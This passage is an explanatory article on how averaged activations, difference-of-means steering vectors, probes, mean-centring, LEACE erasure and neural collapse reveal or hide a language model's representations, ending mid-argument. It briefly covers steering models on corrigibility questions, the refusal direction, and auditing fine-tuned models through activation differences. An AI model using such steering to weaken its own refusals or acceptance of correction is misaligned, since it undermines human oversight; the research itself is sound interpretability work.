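# What averages of activations show and hide about a model's representations

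## What is averaged, and what an average leaves out

A neural network processes its input through a stack of layers, each of which computes a list of numbers called an activation. In a language model, the input is text split into tokens (words or pieces of words), and each layer computes one activation per token. An activation is a vector, so it can be treated as a point in a space with as many dimensions as the list has entries. The small model GPT-2 has 768 dimensions, and larger models have several thousand. Interpretability researchers study what happens inside these networks, and want to know how activations encode concepts such as whether a sentence is true or which emotion a character feels.

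Researchers often study how a model represents a concept by averaging activations. They collect many inputs that share the concept, record the activation each one produces, and take the mean. They then use this mean, or the difference between two such means, to classify new inputs, change the model's behaviour, or describe its representation of the concept. Researchers disagree about whether one vector can do all of this, and neuroscientists had the same dispute over averaged recordings from brain cells before language models existed.

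### Class means, steering vectors and probes

A class is a set of inputs that share a label, such as true statements or prompts about Wednesday. Its class mean, or centroid, is the average of its members' activations at one layer. The difference of means, δ = μ(A) − μ(B), is the vector from the mean of class B, μ(B), to the mean of class A, μ(A).

A steering vector is a vector that researchers add to a model's activations while it runs, to change its behaviour. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, used the usual method. They took questions with two possible answers, one that fits a certain behaviour and one that does not, and recorded the activation of the chat model Llama 2 7B at layer 13 for each answer. The steering vector s is the average difference between the two activations. For every new question, they added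 the same vector λs, where the number λ sets the strength, to the activation h at that layer, whatever h was.

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a property from activations. They can make one from two class means alone, by projecting each activation onto the line through the means and checking which mean it falls nearer to. Braun and colleagues use this line as a diagnostic. They rescale it so that one class mean is at 1 and the other at −1, then check how much the two sets of activations overlap.

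### Examples, pairs and tokens

"The average activation" can mean several things, and papers do not always make it obvious which one they have in mind.

The plain version averages the examples in each class separately, and the classes need not match in size or subject. The paired version matches every example with one that differs only in the property of interest. Zeng, Subramani and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation*, built 100 such pairs for each concept, along the lines of "a teacher is sad" and "a teacher is happy", subtracted the activations within each pair and averaged the differences. For equally weighted matched pairs, this average equals the difference between the class averages, as Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Geometry of Conceptors in Neural-Activation Spaces*. The benefit of pairing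 comes from the data, since both classes now contain the same teachers, chefs and coaches, so the subject matter cancels. Pairing also lets the researcher measure how closely the individual differences point in the same direction as their average, which the steering vector alone does not show. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors in the same direction, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones.

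A story of 200 tokens yields 200 activations at each layer, so researchers also have to decide which of them should represent the story. Zeng and colleagues use the last token's activation for text, because their templates put the decisive word there, but for images they average the activations of all the image tokens.

The choice of token can matter a great deal. *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* (Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan, 2026) compared four tokens at the end of every prompt, all part of the fixed template that announces the assistant's turn. Vectors from the first token could steer Llama 3.1 8B toward 74.5% of the concepts in a group of fears, while vectors from the other three succeeded for only 9.3% to 12.1%. For moods, one of the other three did best, at 99.0%, compared with 72.5% for the first. These vectors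 were found with a supervised method, not by subtracting means, but the paper reports a similar trend for differences of means.

Averaging over tokens is a natural choice for a property that runs through a whole text. *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning* (2026) found that the average captured a text's language better than the last token did, and attributed this to the last token often carrying little more than punctuation. But each example is then already a blend before the class average is taken. The model computes 200 separate activations for a 200-token story, and their mean, which goes into the class average, may not resemble any of them.

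### The offset that all activations share

Researchers seldom use one class mean by itself, because much of it has nothing to do with the class. For example, in *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring*, Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues (2023) averaged GPT-2 XL's activations separately over fantasy, science fiction and sports stories, then looked up which words in the model's vocabulary aligned best with each average. All three averages gave the same five words in the same order: unthinkable, enormous, massive, immense, fateful.

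The cause is an offset. Activations do not scatter around zero; they sit some way off in a common direction. Jorgensen and colleagues write each activation as

x = αf + b + v

where f is the feature that the class shares, α its strength in this example, b an offset common to all activations whatever the input, and v everything peculiar to the example. If the v terms are independent and scatter around zero, they cancel over many examples, and the class mean tends toward αf + b, with α now the average strength. The offset survives. But an average over a broad sample of ordinary text comes out at roughly b alone, so subtracting that baseline mean leaves the feature. This subtraction is mean-centring. After it, the fantasy vector lined up with "enchanted" and "mystical", the science-fiction vector with "humankind" and "interstellar".

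*Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (Adler, Byers and Crovella, 2026) measures the size of b. The method takes the centroid of all occurrences of each of many common tokens, then the centre of those centroids. At GPT-2's last layer, the centre lies 379 units from the origin, while a token's centroid lies on average only 115 units from the centre. In Gemma 2, a small Google model, the last-layer figures are 424 and 281. Offsets this large distort cosine similarity. Suppose two centroids each sit 115 units from GPT-2's centre, in directions perpendicular to each other and to the offset. They share only b, but their cosine similarity is about 0.92.

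The same problem affects comparisons between methods. Researchers often judge a method that extracts directions from activations by whether repeated runs give similar directions. According to *Ablating Archetypes* (2026), any method that keeps its directions close to the mean of uncentred data will look stable by cosine similarity, whatever those directions encode.

Zeng and colleagues found a related problem in UniAR, a model that generates both text and images. At its middle layers, two random activations from text, or two from images, have a cosine similarity of about 0.75. Text and images also occupy separate regions, and the mean of the happy sentences is over ten times as far from the mean of the happy images as the mean of the sad images is. But subtracting the sad mean from the happy mean gives a fairly similar direction for text and images, with a cosine of 0.47. The differences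 between means therefore show a common notion of happiness that the raw means hide.

Centring also helps with steering. For six simple tasks, such as going from a country to its capital, Jorgensen and colleagues averaged the activations of the model GPT-J over worked examples of the task and added the average to a new prompt that had no examples. At layer 15, the model answered correctly 29.2% of the time with the raw average and 45.7% with the centred one. Two of the six tasks account for most of the gain, and centring did not help at every layer. The strength of the offset at a layer also did not predict how much centring would help there, which counts somewhat against the simple explanation that centring helps by removing the offset.

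A difference between two class means needs no centring, since b appears in both and cancels. One can treat the second class in any contrast as a baseline, and the choice of baseline determines what else cancels. *Understanding Counterbalanced Subtractions for Better Activation Additions*, a forum post by ojorgensen (2023), compares several baselines. Subtracting the overall centre from the sports-story mean gave a vector aligned with words like "swirling", "clenched" and "pounding", which are as typical of dramatic prose as of sport. Subtracting the mean of stories in general gave "applause", "scoreboard" and "Wembley". Subtracting an opposite has a different effect, because "love" minus "hate" both adds love and removes hate. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues similarly distinguish subtracting "This film is awful" from "This film is wonderful" and subtracting the neutral "This film lasts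 two hours" from it.

More recent work supports using a baseline drawn from many classes. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on a standard steering benchmark. In all three, subtracting the mean of all class means from a class's mean gave a better steering vector than subtracting the mean of one reference class. But a class mean includes whatever its examples share, including features unrelated to the label, and subtracting a baseline removes only what the baseline contains. When the team skewed the training examples so that about 90% came from a single topic, the centred vector turned toward that topic (cosine 0.849) and its steering score fell by 46%. Deleting the topic direction by hand restored the score.

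### Between-class and within-class variance

In the formula x = αf + b + v, averaging is meant to remove v, which Jorgensen and colleagues treat as noise. But v is also everything that distinguishes one fantasy story from another. An old statistical identity gives the exact amount of variation that averaging removes.

Let classes A and B make up shares p and q of the data, with p + q = 1, and let variance mean the average squared distance from the mean. The path from the overall mean to any example has two legs: from the overall mean to the class mean, and from there to the example. Square the sum of the two legs, average over all examples, and the cross terms vanish, because deviations from a class mean always add up to zero. What remains is

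total variance = p·V(A) + q·V(B) + p·q·|δ|²

V(A) and V(B) are the variances of the two classes around their own means, so the first two terms sum to the within-class variance. The last term is the between-class variance, which depends on the class means only through their difference.

Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues give the identity in a matrix form that also tracks directions. The between-class part lies along a single line, the line of δ, however many dimensions the space has, while the within-class part can extend along all of them. The identity gives the size of each part but doesn't show what the spread represents. Some of the within-class spread may well be about the concept, and some, they warn, may reflect only topic or wording.

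### A worked example

A two-dimensional example shows how much can hide in the within-class terms. Suppose classes A and B are the same size. Half of class A's points are at (4, 1) and the other half are at (−4, 1), while all of class B's points are at (0, −1).

A's mean is (0, 1) and B's is (0, −1), so the difference of means is (0, 2), which points straight up. Every member of A lies exactly 4 units from A's mean, so V(A) = 16, while V(B) = 0. With p = q = ½, the within-class variance is 8 and the between-class variance is ¼ × 4 = 1. The within-class variance, 8 of the 9 units in total, all runs left to right. The two class means coincide in that direction, so their difference has no component along it. Principal component analysis, a standard method for finding the direction of greatest variance, would return the left-to-right direction.

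The difference of means can be used to classify points as A if they lie above the horizontal axis and B if they lie below it. This rule makes no mistakes, even though the difference of means explains only a ninth of the variance. The other 8 units of variance are horizontal, and the rule doesn't need them to tell the classes apart.

The class mean of A, (0, 1), does not describe a typical member, because no members of A lie in the middle. A is multimodal, meaning that its points form more than one separate cluster, and its mean falls in the gap between them. If the two clusters moved out to (400, 1) and (−400, 1), the mean would still be (0, 1).

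Using the vector as a direction to move along is the hard case. Adding (0, 2) to a point of B moves it to (0, 1), which is A's mean but is 4 units from the nearest real member of A. Whether this successfully converts the point to an A depends on what the network's later layers compute from it. If they respond only to height, they will treat the shifted point as an A. If they also respond to the sideways coordinate, the point is off-distribution, unlike any activation that ordinary inputs produce, and the result is unpredictable. When each B is paired with an A, the individual differences are (4, 2) and (−4, 2). Their average is also (0, 2), but each has a cosine of only 0.45 with that average, and their cosine with each other is −0.6.

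This contrived example proves that a class mean can be perfect for one purpose and useless for another, but it is not evidence of how often real classes look like A.

### One vector, three uses

Published work often combines the three uses. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026), a study of Claude Sonnet 4.5 from the AI company Anthropic, is a good example. The researchers had the model write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words. Within each story, they averaged the activations over tokens, starting from the 50th, by which point the emotion should be apparent. They then averaged over the stories for each emotion and subtracted the mean across all emotions. Finally, they removed the main directions of variation found in emotionally neutral text, because they had noticed that the results also reflected other properties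 of the text.

The team added the resulting vectors to the model's activations to change its behaviour. When the model chose between pairs of activities, adding the "blissful" vector on some of them raised their average Elo rating (the scale used in chess) by 212 points, and adding the "hostile" vector lowered it by 303. The team also used the vectors to detect emotions. In a dozen short scenarios that implied an emotion without naming it, the activations tended to line up best with the matching vector. Finally, the team listed the words that each vector makes more likely and grouped similar vectors, such as sadness and grief, into clusters. The main axis of variation among the vectors correlated at 0.81 with human ratings of how pleasant each emotion is.

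Each of these results is good evidence for its own use and much weaker evidence for the others. A vector that shifts the model's preferences need not resemble the activation of any particular sad story, and a neat map of 171 averages describes only the averages. Sofroniew and colleagues went back to the stories and found that the vectors activated most strongly on passages that express or imply the emotion. This is reassuring about what the vectors detect, but it also means that the average over tokens mixed emotional passages with neutral ones.

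Researchers hold four main positions on such averages. Defenders of class means hold that a difference of means is enough for classification and steering, and they have theorems that support this under stated conditions. Others answer that the spread around a class mean carries information about the concept, so a method that keeps only the mean discards signal along with noise. A third position is that many classes contain several distinct groups, which researchers should average separately. The most radical objection is that a model's natural activations lie on or near a curved surface, so their average can lie off that surface and describe a state the model never enters.

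## The case for using class means

Most probes are linear, and so is adding a steering vector. It is a theorem that the class means alone determine whether a linear predictor can detect any difference between the classes.

### When a linear predictor has nothing to work with

An affine predictor computes one score per class from an activation x, using a linear function plus a constant: η(x) = Wx + c. A loss function L(η, i) measures how bad the scores η are when the true class is i. The loss is convex if the loss of an average of two predictions never exceeds the average of their losses. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for training classifiers, is convex. A constant guess gives every input the same scores.

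*LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) proved that the class means are all equal if and only if no affine predictor beats the best constant guess under any convex loss.

The "if" direction needs only Jensen's inequality: for a convex function, the average of the function's values is at least its value at the average point. Take any affine predictor and look at class i alone. Its average loss on the class is at least the loss at its average score. Because the predictor is affine, its average score over the class is simply its score at the class mean, so

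average loss on class i ≥ L(Wμ(i) + c, i)

An affine predictor therefore never does better than it would if every activation equaled its class mean. Now suppose all the class means equal one point μ. The right-hand side becomes L(Wμ + c, i), the loss from giving every input the same scores, Wμ + c. Averaged over the classes, the predictor does no better than this constant guess, and so no better than the best constant guess.

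The converse can be shown by checking whether a small change to the weights improves on the best constant guess. With two classes and cross-entropy loss, the gradient with respect to the weights at that point is −p·q·δ, where p and q are the class shares and δ is the difference of means. If δ is not zero, a small step along δ lowers the loss, so the constant guess can be beaten. The published proof covers any number of classes.

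The theorem also gives a recipe for erasing a concept from a model's activations: make the class means equal. Many edits do this, and LEACE is the affine one that changes the activations least in mean squared distance. For two classes, and a covariance matrix Σ that has an inverse, the formula reduces to

x′ = x − k(x)·δ, with k(x) = δᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ) / δᵀΣ⁻¹δ

Here μ is the overall mean and Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations. The number k(x) measures how far x leans toward one class, giving less weight to directions in which activations vary a lot. The edit then moves x back along δ by that amount. So LEACE uses Σ⁻¹δ to measure the concept and δ to change it. The same split between measuring and changing appears in steering experiments.

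Belrose and colleagues used the method to remove gender information from BERT, an older language model. They also applied it at every layer in turn to measure how heavily larger models rely on part-of-speech information. The edit is even simpler when each input's label is known. A blog post by EleutherAI, the research group where some of the team work, shows that for two classes of equal size, the smallest edit that works subtracts δ/2 from every member of one class and adds δ/2 to every member of the other.

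### Editing a concept without knowing how the model reads it

Erasing is one thing; researchers more often want to push a model toward a concept. Suppose they want it to treat a statement as true. Their labels for "true" may contain human misconceptions, and the model may rely on something merely correlated with truth, such as what most people believe. They don't know which direction in activation space the model reads. An earlier post by EleutherAI shows that δ is the safest direction to move along in this situation. The result rests on these assumptions:

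- The concept has two values, A and B, and the researchers know the exact class means under their own labels.
- The model reads its own version of the concept through a linear score, η(x) = β·x + α. The researchers know neither β nor α.
- This score predicts the researchers' labels better than the best constant guess does. The loss is convex and also monotonic, meaning that a higher score never raises the loss on members of A and never lowers it on members of B.
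- The edit adds a vector of fixed length, in a direction u of the researchers' choosing, and it succeeds if the model's score goes up.

Adding u changes the score by β·u, so the researchers want β·u to be positive without knowing β.

The assumptions first imply that β·δ > 0. Suppose instead that β·δ ≤ 0, so the model's average score on A is no higher than its average score on B. By Jensen's inequality, replacing every score with the average for its class cannot raise the expected loss. Next, replace both class averages with the overall average. This does not lower the score on A or raise the score on B, so by monotonicity it does not raise the loss either. Every input now has the same score, so the model's original scores do no better than a constant guess, which contradicts the third assumption.

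Conversely, any β with β·δ > 0 satisfies the third assumption with a suitable scale and offset. The researchers therefore cannot rule out any direction in that half of the space.

Moving along δ raises the score for every β that remains possible, but for any other direction, some possible β makes the edit lower the score. For example, let δ = (0, 1) and suppose the researchers choose u = (0.6, 0.8), which looks close enough. The model might be using β = (−2, 1), which is allowed because β·δ = 1. Then β·u = −1.2 + 0.8 = −0.4, so moving along u lowers the score by 0.4, while moving along δ would have raised it by 1.

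Researchers who knew β would do better to move along it than along δ, because β gives the largest change for a given length. The case for δ applies when they don't know β, which is normally true with language models.

### Why a good classifier can point the wrong way

An alternative is to train a classifier and steer along its weights. The standard choice is logistic regression, which fits a linear score by minimising cross-entropy. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) explains why its direction can differ from the direction in which the model represents the concept, even when the data contain no misleading correlation.

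To illustrate their argument with numbers, suppose truth shifts an activation by (1, 0) and falsehood shifts it by (−1, 0). A second feature, unrelated to truth, adds s·(1, 1), where s ranges from −3 to 3. Its direction is not perpendicular to the truth direction. True statements then lie along a slanted line, and false ones along a parallel line two units to the left.

The difference of means is (2, 0), exactly the truth direction, because s is independent of truth and cancels. Logistic regression instead moves toward the direction (1, −1), perpendicular to the second feature. When a straight boundary can separate the classes perfectly, continued training turns the weights toward the boundary with the widest margin.

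The direction (1, −1) is a much better classifier than the difference of means. Its score is +1 for every true statement and −1 for every false one, whatever s is. A rule that uses the difference of means alone misclassifies a third of the statements if all values of s are equally likely, because s shifts its score too. But (1, −1) is a worse direction to move along. It equals 2·(1, 0) − (1, 1), so adding it makes a statement "truer" but also turns the second feature down, whereas adding the difference of means changes only truth.

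Marks and Tegmark used δ as a probe and called this method mass-mean probing. For new data from the same source as the training data, they replaced δ with Σ⁻¹δ, where Σ is now the within-class covariance. This correction tilts the classifier to allow for the second feature, but δ remains the candidate for the truth direction.

They tested the idea on Llama 2, a model family now several generations old. The model saw two labelled examples and then a statement about the meaning of a Spanish word, and had to answer TRUE or FALSE. The team added each candidate vector to the activations around the end of the statement, where earlier tests had found information about its truth. They scaled the vector so that, according to the probe, it would turn the average false statement into the average true one. An effect of 0 meant the answers did not change, and 1 meant the model labelled false statements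 TRUE as confidently as true ones, or the reverse. Most of the vectors came from statements about other subjects, such as which country a city is in.

In the 13-billion-parameter model, with vectors from statements about cities and their negations, the difference of means scored 0.85 for turning false into true and 0.97 for turning true into false. Logistic regression scored only 0.33 and 0.52, although the two kinds of probe classified the Spanish statements about equally well. The advantage was smaller in the 70-billion-parameter model. There, the difference of means scored 0.81 for false to true, against 0.61 for logistic regression, but logistic regression did slightly better for true to false, with 1.00 against 0.95.

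A vector can evidently change a model's answers a great deal without strictly being a truth vector. As a control, Marks and Tegmark also built a vector from text that had nothing to do with facts, by contrasting likely and unlikely final words. In the smaller model, this difference of means scored 0.70 and 0.54. Likelihood and truth correlate at 0.95 on the Spanish statements, which may explain part of the result, but they listed it among their open questions.

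Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, repeated the comparison on three newer models, from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with a better design. They did not compare two fixed vectors. They built a continuous range of directions,

w(λ) ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹δ

where Σ is the within-class covariance, I is the identity matrix and λ is a number they varied. With a small λ, the direction takes the within-class spread fully into account; as λ grows, it approaches δ. They also compared all the directions at the same side effect, measured by how much each one changed the model's predictions on neutral Wikipedia sentences. Otherwise a direction might win just by disturbing the model more.

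For both truthfulness and sentiment, in all three models, the best probe was an intermediate direction that corrected for spread. Given one random example with the concept and one without, it scored the right one higher 96% to 98% of the time. The difference of means, δ, did so 60% to 89% of the time. The best direction for steering was closer to δ than the best probe was in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. For truthfulness, the best probe had 21% to 64% of the steering effect of δ, and no direction in the range clearly steered better than δ.

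For sentiment, however, an intermediate direction steered 27% to 56% better than δ, but this gain shrank or vanished when the team used matching texts for probing and steering. So δ is close to the best steering direction in these tests, though not always the best.

Sadeghi and Becker also explain why reading a class from activations and moving activations between classes can call for different directions. The ideal linear classifier has weights Σ⁻¹δ, where Σ is the covariance of the activations and δ is the difference between the class means. Multiplying these weights by Σ gives the direction in which activations typically change as the classifier's score rises, which is δ. The weights can point in a different direction because they filter out distracting variation.

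### The shift that principal components miss

Principal component analysis is another popular way to find a steering vector. *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (Im and Li, 2025) puts it in the same framework as the difference of means and a trained classifier.

They start from matched pairs, one answer that shows the desired behaviour and one that does not. Write d for the difference between the two activations in a pair and d̄ for the average of all such differences. A steering vector v should carry each negative activation as close as possible to its positive partner. The mean squared miss splits into two parts:

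average of |d − v|² = average of |d − d̄|² + |d̄ − v|²

The first part does not depend on v, and the second is zero when v = d̄. So the mean difference is the best constant vector by this measure, for any distribution of pairs with finite averages.

Principal component analysis subtracts the mean from the data and then finds the direction in which the remainder varies most. When researchers apply it to the paired differences, subtracting the mean removes d̄, the shift they want to find. If every pair differed by exactly the same vector, d̄ would equal that vector, but subtracting it would leave only zeros, so principal component analysis could not recover the direction. Applied to the activations themselves, the method finds whatever varies most, which may be topic or length.

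If a classifier's weights start at zero, its first training step points along the difference of class means, for the same reason that the equal-means theorem has a converse. Later steps can move away from that direction, and the usual scaling can make the vector much too short.

Im and Li tested the methods on the chat version of Llama 7B, using two-choice questions about seven behaviours. They used the same layer throughout and tuned each method's strength separately. The difference of means had the highest accuracy on all seven behaviours. On questions about corrigibility (whether the model accepts correction by humans), it reached 90%, compared with 82% for the classifier and 68% for the principal component of the differences. In a plot of these activations, the positive and negative examples separated in a direction nearly perpendicular to the principal component.

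The result held less well for free-form answers, which GPT-4 rated for how well they fitted the behaviour. The difference of means did best on four behaviours and the classifier on three. One of those three was corrigibility, where the classifier moved the rating by 7.58 points on a ten-point scale and the difference of means moved it by 2.28.

However, on questions that the model already answered in the desired way, adding the mean difference lowered the probability of the right answer for every behaviour, by between 7 and 53 percentage points. This is consistent with the derivation, which finds the vector that best moves negative examples to positive ones and does not consider the vector's effect on examples that are already positive.

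### Detection and steering on a common benchmark

*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest comparison of these methods. It covers 500 concepts, such as references to the Golden Gate Bridge, in two sizes of Google's Gemma 2 model, at two layers each. Every supervised method used 144 labelled examples per concept, half with the concept and half without.

For detection, each method had to distinguish passages that contained the concept from passages that didn't, including some hard cases that used a related word in a different sense. The score is the probability that a random positive passage ranks above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance. For steering, each method had to work the concept into the model's answer to an unrelated instruction. A language model gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for whether it included the concept, followed the instruction and was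 fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a 0 on any of them makes the overall score 0.

| Method | Detection (0.5 = chance) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Principal component | 0.652 | 0.105 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns, without labels, to rebuild each activation from a few of thousands of learned features. Researchers had invested heavily in these autoencoders, but the difference of means, which takes one line of code, beat them at both tasks. The same pattern that Marks and Tegmark found also appears in the table, on a larger scale. The linear probe detects concepts as well as the difference of means does, but its steering score is less than half as high.

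The steering result is still poor in absolute terms. Asking the model to include the concept worked almost four times as well. ReFT-r1, a method that Wu and colleagues designed to learn detection and steering together, scored 0.543, so the difference of means is not the best single vector for steering.

The detection result is also somewhat suspect. A classifier that used word counts instead of activations scored 0.914. Also, GPT-4o mini wrote the positive training passages and the Gemma model under test wrote the negative ones, so each difference of means reflects how the two models' writing differs as well as the concept.

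Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) defended sparse autoencoders in *Steering LLMs?*. They suspected that the problem was the descriptions of the features rather than the features themselves. A language model had written the original descriptions. Jørgensen and Hansen instead matched features to the tags that users had put on Stack Exchange posts, and screened the features for their effect on the model's output. Features chosen this way steered the larger Gemma model roughly as well as LoRA, a form of fine-tuning (further training on a smaller dataset) that needs little compute, had done in the original benchmark. That is well above the original score for the difference of means, but still below prompting.

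This shows that sparse autoencoders can steer, but it doesn't settle which method is better. The reply used different concepts and layers, and prompting also did better on the new concepts, which suggests that they were easier. Jørgensen and Hansen did not rerun the difference of means on them. Their features also needed labelled data to be useful, which is all that a difference of means requires.

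### What survives averaging over thousands of texts

In all these cases, the two classes are two kinds of input, but they can also be two models. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, compared models before and after fine-tuning on a narrow subject. They fed both versions the same 10,000 ordinary web texts, unrelated to the subject, and averaged the differences between the two versions' activations at each of the first five token positions.

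Averaging suits this purpose well because both models are given the same text, so differences that depend on the particular text tend to cancel. The average keeps the part of the change that is always present. The team translated this average difference vector into words by inserting it into a prompt and recording which tokens the model predicted next. They also steered the fine-tuned model by adding the vector to its activations. One model had acquired a preference for cats by training only on sequences of numbers. Its vector produced words like "tiger" and "kitty", and steering with it turned a joke about a barista into one about cats.

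The team then gave these readouts to an AI agent, which could also send the models up to five prompts. The agent identified the broad purpose of the fine-tuning for 91% of 33 models. Another agent, which had 50 prompts but no readouts, did so for 39%.

The method works poorly when the fine-tuning data is diverse. Mixing unrelated text into the data weakened the trace, and the agents mostly failed when half the data was unrelated. Ordinary chat training left little or no trace. Minder and colleagues think the trace is a kind of overfitting, in which a network trained only on examples about baking can lower its loss by representing baking all the time. Averaging works well for finding a constant shift like this, but diverse training does not produce one.

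Averaging over the tokens of a single text raises a different issue, because each token's activation depends on the tokens before it. Wang, Isola and Cheung (2026), in *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)*, had Qwen3-14B read 1,024 image captions and write 128 tokens imagining each scene. To find which summary of those 128 activations best captured the scene, they tested whether captions with similar summaries belonged to images that a separate vision model also represented as similar. The mean over all the tokens did better than any single token's activation, including the last, which can depend on all the others.

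Averaging might help only because it removes noise. To test this, the team added random noise to the averages and compared the noisy versions with the originals. The originals matched the images better, but this advantage disappeared when the team shuffled the pairing of captions and images. Mixing activations from the beginning, middle and end of a generation also helped, as did mixing several generations from the same caption, so different tokens seem to carry different parts of the content.

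The benefit did not extend to prompt tokens, where the average was no better than the best single tokens near the end. Early prompt tokens cannot draw on later ones, so including them in the average may dilute the information. Wang and colleagues also report that the model cannot continue generating from such an average, even though it summarizes 128 states well. This is probably because the average is unlike any activation that generation produces.

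Much research on model behaviour now depends on averages like these. The refusal direction, which researchers use to study how chat models decline requests, is a difference of means, as Sadeghi and Becker note. Anthropic's study of emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5 uses averaged story activations. *Reading Between The Lines* (2026), which analyses simulated legal testimony, used much the same method to build 23 emotion vectors from Llama 3.1 8B. Each is the average over 125 stories, five on each of 25 topics, minus the average over all the emotions. None of the stories could include the name of its emotion, so that the vectors would not simply track the word. Using the same topics for every emotion is a sensible precaution, but it doesn't show whether 125 stories about fear have one thing in common or several.

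### The limits of the theorems

The equal-means theorem applies to convex losses but not to accuracy, so a straight boundary can still classify well when the class means are equal. Suppose 90% of class A lies at 1 and the remaining 10% at −9, while all of class B lies at 0. Both means are 0, so no affine predictor beats a constant guess under cross-entropy. But the rule "call it A if it is above 0.5" correctly classifies 90% of A and all of B.

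The theorem also doesn't cover nonlinear predictors, and the later layers of a language model are nonlinear. Classes with equal means can still differ in their spread or shape. Even the erasing edit that uses known labels can make a concept easier to recover. In preliminary experiments by EleutherAI, networks trained from scratch on the edited data often recovered the concept better than networks trained on the original data, because an edit that depends on the label leaves information about the label in the data.

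The result on worst-case editing guarantees the sign of the effect but not its size. The model's β may be almost perpendicular to δ, in which case the effect is in the right direction but too small to notice. The result also assumes that the model reads the concept through a linear score, which is a substantial assumption about a deep network, and it doesn't account for anything else the edit disturbs.

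Im and Li's vector is optimal only among constant vectors, and only on average over the pairs. The leftover term, the average of |d − d̄|², can be very large, and then even the best constant vector fits nearly every pair badly. Distance between activations is also only a proxy for behaviour, as the mixed results on free-form answers suggest.

All of these results hold even when the class mean resembles none of the class's members, as in the earlier two-cluster example.

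## The case that spread around the mean carries information

Averaging treats the differences between members of a class as noise. This is nearly correct for one kind of network, because training removes almost all of those differences.

### Image classifiers that collapse onto their means

Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, trained image classifiers of three standard designs on seven datasets. They kept training long after the networks had stopped making mistakes on the training images. At the last layer before the output, they saw four changes happen together, which they named neural collapse:

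- The within-class spread shrinks toward zero, so the activation of every training image approaches its class mean.
- The class means, measured from the overall mean, approach equal lengths and equal angles, as far apart as possible. With ten classes, the cosine between any two of them approaches −1/9.
- The weights that the output layer uses for each class line up with that class's mean.
- The network's decisions approach a simple rule, which is to choose the class with the nearest mean.

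In a fully collapsed network, the class mean would work for all three uses. It would give the direction to move in and the rule for classifying, and it would describe every member accurately.

Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023), in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, studied the small spread that remains. They merged the ten classes of CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs, in pairs, so that airplanes shared a label with dogs, and cats with ships. A network trained on the five merged labels collapsed by the standard measures, but the original classes were still separated within each tight cluster, with airplanes apart from dogs, for example.

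The team ran a clustering algorithm on each merged class without the original labels, then trained a linear classifier on the ten groups it found. This classifier sorted new images into the original ten classes with 93% accuracy, about as well as a network trained on all ten labels. The separation was still visible after 1,000 passes through the training data. It also reflected how similar the objects were. In a dataset with 100 classes and natural groupings, bicycles and motorcycles mixed together, but both stayed apart from buses and trains. The effect appeared in two of the network designs, ResNet and DenseNet, but not in a third, VGG.

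The size of the spread is therefore a poor measure of how much information it carries. Very little of the variance in this network lay within the merged classes, but that little was enough to tell an airplane from a dog. Conversely, a large spread may be mostly noise. This matters for language models, where the spread is very large.

### Language models keep most of their spread

A language model is also a classifier, with one class for each possible next token. In *Linguistic Collapse*, Wu and Papyan (2024) trained 230 small language models on simple children's stories and looked for neural collapse. Conditions for it were poor because the vocabulary had 29,233 tokens but the activations had at most 1,024 dimensions, so the class means could not all be at equal angles. Similar contexts can also lead to different tokens. Over half of the text sequences begin with "Once upon a time", but only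 about three-quarters of those continue with a comma, so the activation for that phrase can't equal both the comma's class mean and another token's.

Larger models and longer training seemed to reduce the within-class spread, and the class with the nearest mean matched the model's own prediction more often. But the class means never lined up with the output weights. The trend in spread is doubtful because Wu and Papyan divided the variance by the fourth power of the distance between means, not by its square. Their measure therefore depends on the units, so multiplying every activation by 10 lowers it by a factor of 100. The class means grew longer in their wider models, which would lower the measure even if the shape of the classes stayed the same.

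*Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* (Abrahao, 2026) reports that the same kind of measure produced a spurious trend in an earlier version of the paper. The current version uses shares of the total variance instead. The study covers 14 models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, run on Wikipedia text. It groups activations at the next-to-last layer by the token that comes next, then sorts these tokens into ten categories by how close their mean activations are.

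Applying the variance identity twice splits the total variance into three parts. For example, if one category were the days of the week, the activations just before "Monday" would vary with context, the mean for "Monday" would differ from the mean for "Tuesday", and the mean for all seven days would differ from the means of other categories.

| Source of variance | 13 models | GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|
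| Context, among activations with the same next token | 79–91% | 69% |
| Differences between token means in a category | 4–13% | 4% |
| Differences between category means | 4–12% | 28% |

GPT-2 XL is unusual because its token means lie almost along a single line. In the other models, the shares stayed roughly the same when the number of distinct tokens rose from about 500 to 26,000, and they showed no consistent trend with model size. Describing these models by their category means alone leaves out about nine-tenths of the variance.

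### Does prediction require the spread?

Abrahao argues that spread around the mean carries information, and proves a version of this claim for categories of two tokens. Suppose the tokens are "he" and "she", and let q be the probability of "he" given that the next token is one of the two. The model computes q from the activation h by applying the logistic function, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, to u·h plus a constant, where u is the difference between the two tokens' output weights.

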